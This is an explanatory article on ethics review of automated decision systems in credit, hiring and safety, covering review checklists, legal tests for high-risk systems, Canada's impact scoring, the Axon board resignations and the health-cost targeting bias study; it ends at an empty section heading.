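# Ethics review checklists for automated decisions in credit, hiring and safety

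## What an ethics review of an automated decision is

An ethics review is a structured examination of how a system affects people. It ends in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Organisations hold these reviews for software that makes or informs high-impact decisions, which are those with legal, financial, physical or similarly serious effects on a person. Examples include whether someone gets a loan, an interview, or a visit from a child-protection worker. Reviewers often work from a checklist, a fixed list of questions or actions that they must complete and support with evidence.

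Practice is uneven. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, and eight of them reported some kind of review board. The boards differed in who sat on them, how much they looked at, and whether they could stop anything. (The researchers sought out people likely to take part in this work, so eight out of 17 is no guide to organisations in general.)

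### A lender's request, from intake to re-examination

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that wants to use its card transaction records and credit histories to decide which new loan applications to approve. Its developers run a machine-learning algorithm over the records of customers who did and did not repay. The algorithm finds patterns of transactions associated with repayment and produces a model that estimates, from a new applicant's history, the probability that this person will repay. The bank then sets a rule that turns the probability into a yes or a no. Previously, a loan officer made this decision with some discretion, which the rule removes.

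A review of this system would begin with intake, where someone describes the proposal and someone else decides how closely to look at it. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* disclosure describes a workable test. A use is "sensitive" if it could significantly affect life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and teams must notify a central office about every such use. Loan scoring clearly qualifies. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company supported more than 450 of these sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, alongside nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Intake is also the easiest time to ask whether the bank should automate the decision at all, which Caetano and colleagues put ahead of any question about how. They also warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever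 the assessment leaves room for discretion, which is a good reason not to let the lending team assess its own proposal.

Next, the reviewers choose which questions apply. For the bank, they remove questions about physical injury and keep those about accuracy, unequal treatment, explanations and complaints. Someone should record which questions were removed, because a team could also use this step to avoid awkward ones.

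The bank then supplies evidence that a reviewer can check for each question, such as error rates for different groups of past applicants, an account of the gaps in the data, a draft of the refusal letter, or the name of the person who will handle complaints. Some of the health and finance boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about examine every model and require measurements as well as documents. Other boards read only documentation, so they depend on whatever the developers chose to write down.

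The review's decision can be quite formal. Under *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for companies that develop medical AI, everyone involved holds a minuted meeting to agree whether the work is "good enough" to deploy. Someone with executive authority must attend. If the work falls short, they set new metrics and repeat the process. Five of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees had committees that could give a go or no-go decision, whether by majority, unanimity, consensus or through the co-chairs. Speed varied even more: a finance interviewee described near-instant approval for low-risk models and two weeks to a month for complex ones, while the full process at one health organisation could take over a year.

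Suppose the bank's model predicts well overall but wrongly turns down too many people with short credit histories. The reviewers might approve it on the condition that the bank uses it only for small loans, has a loan officer read every refusal in that group, and provides new results in six months. They might also reject it. Microsoft refused a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling the use "premature", as Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

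An approval can become outdated because applicants and the economy change, and because a bank that likes its model will want to use it for mortgages as well. Reviewers therefore set a date or a trigger for looking again. Seven of the 17 interviewees said ongoing monitoring was difficult, and Microsoft describes its recent changes as a move from point-in-time assessment to continuous governance.

### How it differs from legal compliance, research ethics, impact assessment and audit

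An ethics review of an automated decision considers harms that are legal as well as those that break the law. In some places, the law also specifies which systems need a review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, a chart of harms, includes both kinds. It classes refusing credit to everyone in certain neighbourhoods as unlawful, and raising car-insurance prices for night-shift workers as an outcome that is typically legal but still strikes people as unfair. A lawyer checking compliance could consider only the unlawful harms, but an ethics reviewer has to consider both, and should stop a bank's model if it causes an unlawful one.

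Research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, protect people who take part in research. A bank that scores its own customers is generally not doing research on them. None of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought these boards were sufficient for governing AI. They pointed out that the boards cover only research, that data projects are often exempt, and that the boards were not designed to monitor a system for years after launch. An AI project can still need research ethics approval, which one health interviewee described as a separate requirement within the organisation's AI process.

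An impact assessment is a written study, made before a system is used, of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The bank's own staff can write the assessment, but in the review other people read it, test it and decide. European data-protection law requires such an assessment when handling personal data puts people's rights at high risk, so a reviewer in Europe will often have one to start from.

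In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks it, or its ethics review, against stated criteria. The review has to set criteria, such as how large a gap between groups a bank should accept, and the auditor then checks whether the bank meets them. Among the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, only those in finance had audits in active use, and the obstacle interviewees mentioned most often was that nobody had defined what an effective audit would check. Reviewers can require an audit as a condition of approval, and auditors can examine whether a review took place as described. Many banks already divide such work into what Caetano and colleagues call three lines of defence: the business manages its own risks, a risk and compliance function advises and checks, and internal audit reports separately to the board. Ethics review fits most naturally in the second line.

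### Actions to confirm and questions to argue over

Reviewers can work without a fixed checklist. Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, reviewed a child-protection tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, under nine headings of their own, including consent, stigma and staff training. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, examined another Allegheny project and included chapters on data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose needs) and function creep (a system drifting into uses nobody approved). The earlier review has no heading for either topic. Different systems raise different issues, but some of the variation in headings surely comes from the reviewers, and a checklist reduces it.

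Checklist items come in two types. Some name an action, and the reviewer confirms that somebody took it. Others are questions that people have to think through, and the useful result is their reasoning.

Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio et al., mixes the two. It follows a product through six stages (Envision, Define, Prototype, Build, Launch and Evolve) and ties each stage to meetings that product teams already hold, such as design reviews and the ship review before launch. At the Prototype stage, the team documents the characteristics and limitations of its datasets. At Launch, it sets up a process for deciding when to roll the system back or shut it down. A reviewer can ask to see both. At Envision, however, the team considers "whether the system should exist", and then who will gain power from it and who will lose some. A document can't settle those questions, so the bank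 would need a real conversation about applicants whom a loan officer might have heard out but who will now be judged by a score.

In each of the first four stages, a team that finds a potential harm and cannot revise the system to mitigate it must document why and "consider aborting development". After launch, the equivalent is rolling back or shutting down the system. The documentation requirement is the most useful part of the list because it creates a record of the team's reasoning. Madaio et al. say that completing the items does not guarantee fairness, and they expect teams to add, revise and remove items to suit the product.

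The European list has a different build. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), sorted its questions by value instead of by stage. The European Commission had set up the group, and more than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. There are seven requirements:

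- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

An organisation assesses itself, ideally with a team of data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will use the system. The group wants a fundamental rights impact assessment done first, and it does not guarantee that a system which has been through the list meets the seven requirements.

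This list also includes both actions to confirm and matters for deliberation. The team confirms whether it provided a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. It has to deliberate about fairness, where the questions are whether it considered other definitions before choosing its own and whether it consulted the affected communities about the right one. Yet nearly every item is phrased as a yes-or-no question. One is whether the organisation considered establishing an ethics review board, and a manager who thought about it only briefly can truthfully answer yes. Reviewers can fix this by requiring the reasoning along with the answer. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does so for trade-offs between requirements, which it wants "well reasoned and properly documented".

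Critics have long worried that checklists turn ethics into box-ticking. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) respond by claiming less for their checklist, which is derived from the European one. It is deliberately incomplete and is meant to help people start; the ethical work happens in the group discussion that follows. In their training sessions, lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while engineers often began with technical robustness, which is a fair argument for including both in a review. They did not measure what participants learned, and whether checklists change what organisations do is a separate empirical question.

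### Credit, hiring and safety

Credit decisions determine whether someone can borrow, how much and at what price. Hiring decisions determine who sees a vacancy, who gets an interview and who gets the job. Safety decisions involve two kinds of system. In the first, an error can injure someone directly. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a detector that misses pedestrians because of their skin colour. In the second, the system helps decide whether to protect someone. A child-protection score injures nobody by itself, but a score that is too low can leave a child in danger, and one that is too high can bring investigators to a family that has done nothing wrong.

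In all three domains, responsibility falls on both the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it to make decisions. If a bank buys its scoring model, the vendor is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. The distinction matters because the vendor knows what went into the model, while the bank knows who is applying. Microsoft's latest internal standard has separate chapters for the two roles and is the first version to include one for deployers.

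A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, disability or age. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait, as when a hiring tool automatically excludes candidates by birth year. Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, filtering applicants by how near they live to work can exclude people of colour where neighbourhoods are segregated. The Future of Privacy Forum, which supplies both examples, classifies the second as typically legal but unfair, but warns that the classification depends on the legal regime. Whether the filter is lawful also depends largely on whether the employer can justify it.

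### Values in conflict: the Allegheny screening score

Most reviews consider four values: equal treatment, avoiding harm, autonomy (people's control over their own lives and information) and accountability, meaning that somebody must answer for a decision and be able to explain it. These values often support the same decision, but in Allegheny County they conflicted.

Allegheny County has used its screening tool since August 2016. When a caller reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the software uses linked county records to produce a score. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes this score as the estimated likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A call screener considers the score when deciding whether to open an investigation.

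Avoiding harm is a reason to use every record that improves the prediction, but equal treatment is a reason to leave some out. Dare and Gambrill noted that Black children in the data were almost three times as likely as white children to have had some contact with the child welfare system, and a model that learns from biased records can repeat the bias. Using the records also compromises families' autonomy, since they never agreed to this use of their data and had no real choice about handing some of it over. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* notes that the human judgments such tools supplement "are biased and imperfect" too, so dropping the tool does not restore fairness.

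The county asked Dare and Gambrill for an independent opinion, and they found the tool ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations. They argued that screeners were already making these decisions, with more errors than the model and errors that were harder to see. On consent, they thought it important that the tool scores a child after a call about that child, instead of scoring every child at birth. On race, they contrasted the tool with policing software, which recommends more stops of young Black men because of past stops. In Allegheny, they argued, a high score leads to a closer look, which can correct the score, and then to help.

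Their case depends mostly on that last argument, which holds only to the extent that an investigation helps. An investigation can also end with a child's removal from home. They also found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument, but their own discussion of biased records supplies one, because a model can predict the records accurately and still be wrong about the families.

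The county accepted much of the advice. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported three hours of staff training, access to scores only for trained people who needed them, two outside evaluations, and a plan to revisit the model within a year. Its official policy was that the score should never override a worker's judgment. The department saw no relevant concern about consent or privacy, because screeners could already look up the same data. The reviewers had asked for protocols on information about relatives who were not the focus of a call, but the response contained none. They had also insisted that the county must not treat the tool as a chance to cut child-protection resources, and the department made no promise about this.

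## Deciding which systems are reviewed and who can stop them

An organisation may run hundreds of automated systems, too many to examine closely, so whoever handles intake assigns each one a level of review: none, a quick check, a full ethics review, or a full ethics review plus approval from someone senior. If a system is wrongly exempted from review at this stage, nobody will test it for unfair results.

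Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads the 400 CVs sent in for a vacancy and ranks them by predicted fit. A recruiter looks at the ranking and chooses whom to interview. Whoever sorts this system needs five facts:

- the domain, which is hiring
- the effect on the person, who may lose the chance of a job
- the influence of the output, which depends on how far down the ranking the recruiter reads
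- reversibility, which is poor, since the vacancy will probably be gone before anyone corrects a mistake
- the number of people affected, which is 400 for one vacancy but could be hundreds of thousands if many employers buy the tool

On these facts the tool needs a full review. Software that only finds interview slots for people the recruiter has already chosen needs a quick check at most. Influence is the hardest of the five to establish because it depends on how busy people use a score. The legal tests also differ most on influence.

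### One CV-ranking tool under four legal tests

An AI system can count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as the software in robot-assisted surgery, or it can have a use that the Act lists as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of listed uses such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring that denies people a loan.

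The tool stays on that list even if a recruiter reads its ranking. Article 6(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that evaluates applicants from their CVs almost certainly profiles them and is therefore high-risk.

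Employers have time to prepare because the Act's high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance harder than expected. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

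The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers tools whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision in a domain such as lending, employment, insurance or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. The statute lists ranking as one such effect, so the CV tool is covered unless the recruiter more or less ignores it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no blanket exclusion for decisions reviewed by a human. An employer might still argue that the tool has no material influence if the recruiter checks every output against the application and forms an independent judgment. To do that here, the recruiter would have to read all 400 CVs, which the employer bought the tool to avoid.

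California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they cover systems that replace human decisions, not those that only influence them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, which covers technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human judgment when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan calls this a relatively high bar. The rules would not cover the tool if the recruiter understands the ranking, weighs it with other information and has authority to depart from it. An earlier draft from the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which could well have included the ranking.

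If the recruiter opens only the top 20 CVs, a human has considered 20 people. The other 380 have arguably lost their chance through the ranking alone, so California's rules might apply to their rejections even though a recruiter "uses" the tool. An employer that relies on human involvement should be able to show that it extends to the people who were turned down.

The US federal rule is a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers only the agencies' own use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety, credit or employment, with or without human oversight. Agencies must presume that AI used for pre-employment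 screening is high-impact, though an official can rebut the presumption in writing.

The memorandum was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on applying it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM accepts that CV screening and ranking fall under the presumption. But it considers that the output is typically not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the evidence and justifies the decision from it. For ranking, OPM's conditions include that an official review and certify the results. If officials merely ratify the software's output, the agency must treat the screening as high-impact. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but each agency remains responsible for its own determination.

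| Rule | Deciding question | Start | The CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Is this use on the high-risk list? | 2 December 2027 | High-risk |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Does the output materially influence the decision? | 1 January 2027 | Within the law if the ranking affects who gets an interview |
| California privacy rules | Does the output replace or substantially replace human judgment? | 1 January 2027 | Probably outside for CVs the recruiter properly considers; doubtful for the rest |
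| US federal M-25-21 | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply | Presumed high-impact, but an agency can document why it is not |

California's rules also apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado has no such threshold and includes nonprofits.

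A system covered by one of these laws does not always get an ethics review. Colorado's duties mostly concern documentation, notices, records and a chance to have a decision reconsidered, whereas OMB requires testing, an impact assessment and an independent reviewer. An organisation writing its own intake form is still best off borrowing Colorado's question. It covers tools that leave the final choice to a person, and an employer can't avoid review by pointing to a recruiter's job description.

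### Canada's score and its four levels

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score, before they put a system into production. The directive covers technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it, so a department could not exempt a ranking tool just because a recruiter reads the output.

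The department answers one set of questions about risk and another about mitigation, meaning steps taken to reduce the risk. The risk questions deal with the project, the algorithm, the kind of decision, its effects and the data. Each answer carries points. As the method stood in 2025, the calculation had four steps:

1. Add the risk points to get the raw impact score, *R*.
2. Add the mitigation points to get the mitigation score, *M*.
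3. If *M* is at least 80% of the maximum available, multiply *R* by 0.85. Otherwise leave *R* unchanged.
4. Divide the result by the maximum possible raw score and read off the level.

A result of up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The levels correspond to effects that range from brief and reversible to permanent. Some of the main duties are:

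| Level | Outside expert review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system | None |
| II | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Requirements for notices, explanations and staff training also become stricter as the level rises.

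Suppose a department's CV-ranking tool scores 58% of the maximum for risk and 82% for mitigation. The mitigation score passes the 80% threshold, so the result is 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is Level II. With a mitigation score of 79%, the department would get no deduction and the tool would stay at 58%, which is Level III. The department would then need the deputy head's approval and a human to make the final decision, neither of which is required at Level II.

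The deduction changes the level only for systems just above a boundary. A tool can drop from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59% (50 ÷ 0.85), and from Level IV to Level III only if it is below about 88% (75 ÷ 0.85). Mitigation can never lower a system by two levels. This limit is sensible because careful documentation doesn't make a lost job or a wrongful detention less serious.

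The method has two weaknesses. Officials fill in the questionnaire about their own project, so a team at 79% has an incentive to change one of its answers. The points are also added together, so low scores for a simple algorithm and clean data can offset a severe effect on a few people. A reviewer should look at the answers on severity and reversibility separately and be able to raise the level.

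### How systems avoid review

Calling a tool advisory is probably the easiest way to keep it out of a review. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed much of OPM's guidance but objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still avoid the high-impact label. He considered applicant evaluation the most striking example. OPM is concerned about delay. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, it says the average federal hire takes 87 days and describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

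OPM also reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit them from adopting a system, so they have less reason to avoid the label. Systems with the label must have testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and other safeguards, and it seems reasonable to require all of these for software that ranks applicants for public jobs.

Some agencies changed how they labeled systems around the April 2026 deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. Reclassification doesn't prove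 evasion, since a records system may have been on the list by mistake. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, so outsiders should be able to judge whether the change was warranted.

Reviewers can test an "advisory" label by comparing the tool's rankings with the decisions people made. If recruiters filled 48 of their last 50 interview lists entirely from the tool's top 20 names, the tool is choosing the candidates. The recruiters might independently agree with it, but the employer would need evidence, such as a trial in which they read the CVs before seeing the ranking.

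Splitting a decision into parts can have the same effect as relabelling it. OPM assesses several hiring tasks separately: drafting qualification requirements and interview questions, matching CVs to minimum qualifications, explaining why a candidate is a good match, and ranking. It would typically treat each task as not high-impact if the right human checks were in place. An agency could therefore have one AI write the criteria, another apply them and a third rank the candidates, without a full assessment of the whole process. OPM requires experts to validate AI-drafted criteria against the duties of the job, which would catch some errors but would not show how small errors at each stage combine. The intake form should describe the whole decision, from advertisement to job offer, and list every tool that contributes to it.

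An organization that buys a tool from a vendor may assume that the developer has reviewed the system, and so review nothing itself. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase the risk and impact assessments should happen. The best time is before signing, because the buyer can still walk away or demand test results. OMB does not accept a vendor's secrecy as a reason to skip testing. An agency without access to the code or data must test the system another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs, or by sending the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

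Colorado's law will help buyers by requiring developers to disclose known limitations, inappropriate uses and, as far as they know them, the categories of training data. But developers owe this information only for tools marketed, configured or sold for consequential decisions. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot may get no such documents, even though the employer may still have a deployer's duties. Intake therefore needs to cover staff use of ordinary office software as well as the systems the organisation buys for hiring.

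Finally, an approved system can escape further review through function creep, as when an employer uses a model to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and later applies it to promotions. Under Colorado's law, a business that deliberately changes a tool's use so that it becomes a covered system takes on the developer's duties. OMB requires reassessment after a significant change in context, scope or purpose. It exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but a popular pilot can easily run longer than planned. An approval should therefore name the use, the group of people and an expiry date.

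Under the EU's amended AI Act, whether software in a product is a safety component depends on the purpose its provider gives it. Software meant solely for convenience or better performance does not qualify. Reviewers should check whether users rely on such software for safety anyway.

### Who sits on the review, when it meets and whether it can refuse

The rules for federal agencies provide a fairly detailed model of a review body. The larger agencies must have an AI governance board chaired by someone at deputy secretary level, near the top of the department. Its members must represent legal counsel, privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, data, statistics, cybersecurity and budget, and the board consults outside experts as needed. It has no seat for people affected by the decisions, though agencies must offer the public a way to give feedback where appropriate.

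It is harder to tell who can stop a system. An independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the system, comments on the impact assessment but has no veto. The comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give the official's role to whoever is accountable for the programme's outcome, so the person deciding whether the risk is acceptable may also be the person who most wants the system. The chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system and has to both promote adoption and oversee risk, duties that can conflict.

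OMB's firmest control requires an agency to safely discontinue any high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless an exemption or waiver applies. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it catches missing tests and paperwork. It is less useful when a system has completed every step but is still a bad idea. Somebody needs the authority to refuse those systems.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, shows what can happen when a review body lacks that authority. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts, which had influence for a time. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.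 On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings.

Nine board members resigned within days. They objected that the company had gone ahead despite their vote and had added a use in schools that they had never properly reviewed. In their public statement, they said they had pleaded with Axon before the announcement to hold back. They also objected to the plan's constant surveillance and doubted the drones would stop a mass shooting.

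Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, saw the announcement as the start of a public discussion about an idea still years from use, and said it wasn't a launch timetable. He paused the project and regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. His position has some merit because executives, unlike outside advisers who meet a few times a year, answer for what a company builds. A company might also reasonably want to discuss a controversial product in public before finishing its design.

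But the order of events counts against Axon. The board had rejected a narrow trial by trained police officers, and the company responded by publicly proposing a broader and riskier use. If Axon wanted a discussion, it could have put the school proposal to the board first and published the disagreement. The board's vote alone did not stop the company. The pause came at almost the same time as the resignations and amid wide public criticism, so it is hard to tell which of them led to it.

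An organisation can give an advisory board's advice some weight by committing in writing to bring certain proposals to the board before announcing them, treat use in a new setting as a new proposal, and publish its reasons whenever it overrides a vote. Advice is not enough for systems that could kill or seriously injure someone. A named person or committee outside the product team should have to approve such a system before anyone uses it, and should be free to refuse.

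## Checking the purpose, the prediction target and the data

A full review should begin with validity, which is how well a score measures or predicts what the organisation uses it to judge. Fairness tests come afterwards because a worthless system can pass them. For example, hiring software that ranked applicants at random would, over many applicants, select men and women at the same rate and reject good candidates of both sexes equally often. But its rankings would not help the employer identify who can do the job.

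Some real products may not be much better. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) notes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of its product's validity. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same recording a much higher score when testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Equalising the scores of men and women would not fix this problem, because glasses and bookshelves are not evidence of skill.

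A fairness test also treats the outcome recorded in the data as the truth. If that is the wrong outcome to predict, equal error rates show only that the system predicts it equally accurately for each group.

### From the aim to the number a model predicts

Reviewers first need a sentence that states the decision and its aim, such as "choose 500 patients for extra nursing so that fewer of them need emergency care". An aim such as "improve care" is too vague to test. Caetano and colleagues treat it as critical in their suitability questionnaire that an organisation can measure how well a system meets its goal and detect unintended side effects. If managers leave the aim vague, technologists will have to choose one, and Narayanan warns that they may choose whatever is technically convenient.

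Next, the reviewers name the target, the recorded quantity that the model predicts. They should take it from the training data because a public description can be misleading. Allegheny County describes its child-protection score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the target as placement into foster care or multiple referrals within two years. Callers make referrals and officials arrange placements, so the model predicts what other people will do about a family. Those actions are related to harm, but a watchful neighbour's calls can raise a family's score, and an isolated child can suffer without anyone calling.

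The third step is to ask how the target differs from the quantity that matters. The systems and targets below come from Wang and colleagues.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart (loans) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Someone on a low salary may reliably repay a small loan |
| HireVue (hiring) | Job performance | Success after joining a firm, by a measure such as sales | A strong seller may be rude to customers |
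| COMPAS (pre-trial release) | Risk of crime or missing court | Re-arrest within two years or missing court | Police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods |

Almost every target is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another. A system should therefore be judged on how large the difference between the two quantities is and whose cases it affects, not rejected just because a difference exists. The last step is to compare the system with a simple rule, a human process and no system at all.

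### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known example of a bad target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

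The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors to consider for enrolment. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims and excluded race. Its prediction target was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

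The study compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a reviewer who checked the scores against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Black patients' costs were lower because they received less care,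 so the algorithm, which used cost as a measure of need, underestimated how much care they needed.

To measure the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients were equally ill at that cutoff. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in the simulation, though no hospital achieved that increase.

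They then trained three new models, still without race, and changed only the target. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
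| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model identified sick patients more accurately but expensive patients less accurately, so a hospital had to decide which patients it wanted to find.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

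Caetano and colleagues report that the company nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because it had never intended the cost model to be the only basis for choosing patients. Doctors did have a say, but they made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band.

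Counting chronic conditions is also flawed, because it misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. People with poor access to care may therefore be sicker than even the new target suggests. The study also did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, which health systems assume when they use such scores.

### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues think a bad target is only one of several faults common to a whole class of systems. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. A welfare program that applies fixed eligibility rules is outside the definition, and so is software that imitates past human decisions. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined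 eight consequential ones against seven objections:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring will not keep her.
2. The target differs from what the organisation cares about, as cost differs from need.
3. The training data do not match the people whom the system will score. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts detain too many people.
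4. Lives are hard to predict. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), but an outside study found 0.63.
5. Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove differences in performance between groups that arise from underlying inequality.
6. Proper appeals need explanations and staff, which use up the savings from automation. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and they had no effective way to challenge it.
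7. People adapt to the score. One proposed formula for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed younger, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys.

The researchers found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. "Partial" can mean evidence from a similar system or the researchers' own analysis, and they chose the eight partly because their effects were severe. The results therefore don't establish how often ordinary systems fail. The researchers conclude that the developer should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. Their 2023 draft called these systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version argues that this type of system fails "on its own terms".

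Reviewers can test the first four of the seven objections on a particular system, and developers can sometimes fix the faults found. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases from a bad target "are fixable", which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that redesign cannot easily avoid these faults. Wang and colleagues could reply that the improved target is still a proxy, but the improvement mattered to patients. Their position on the burden of proof is more convincing, because the developer has the data and the model, while the people being scored have neither.

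### Whether human judgement does better

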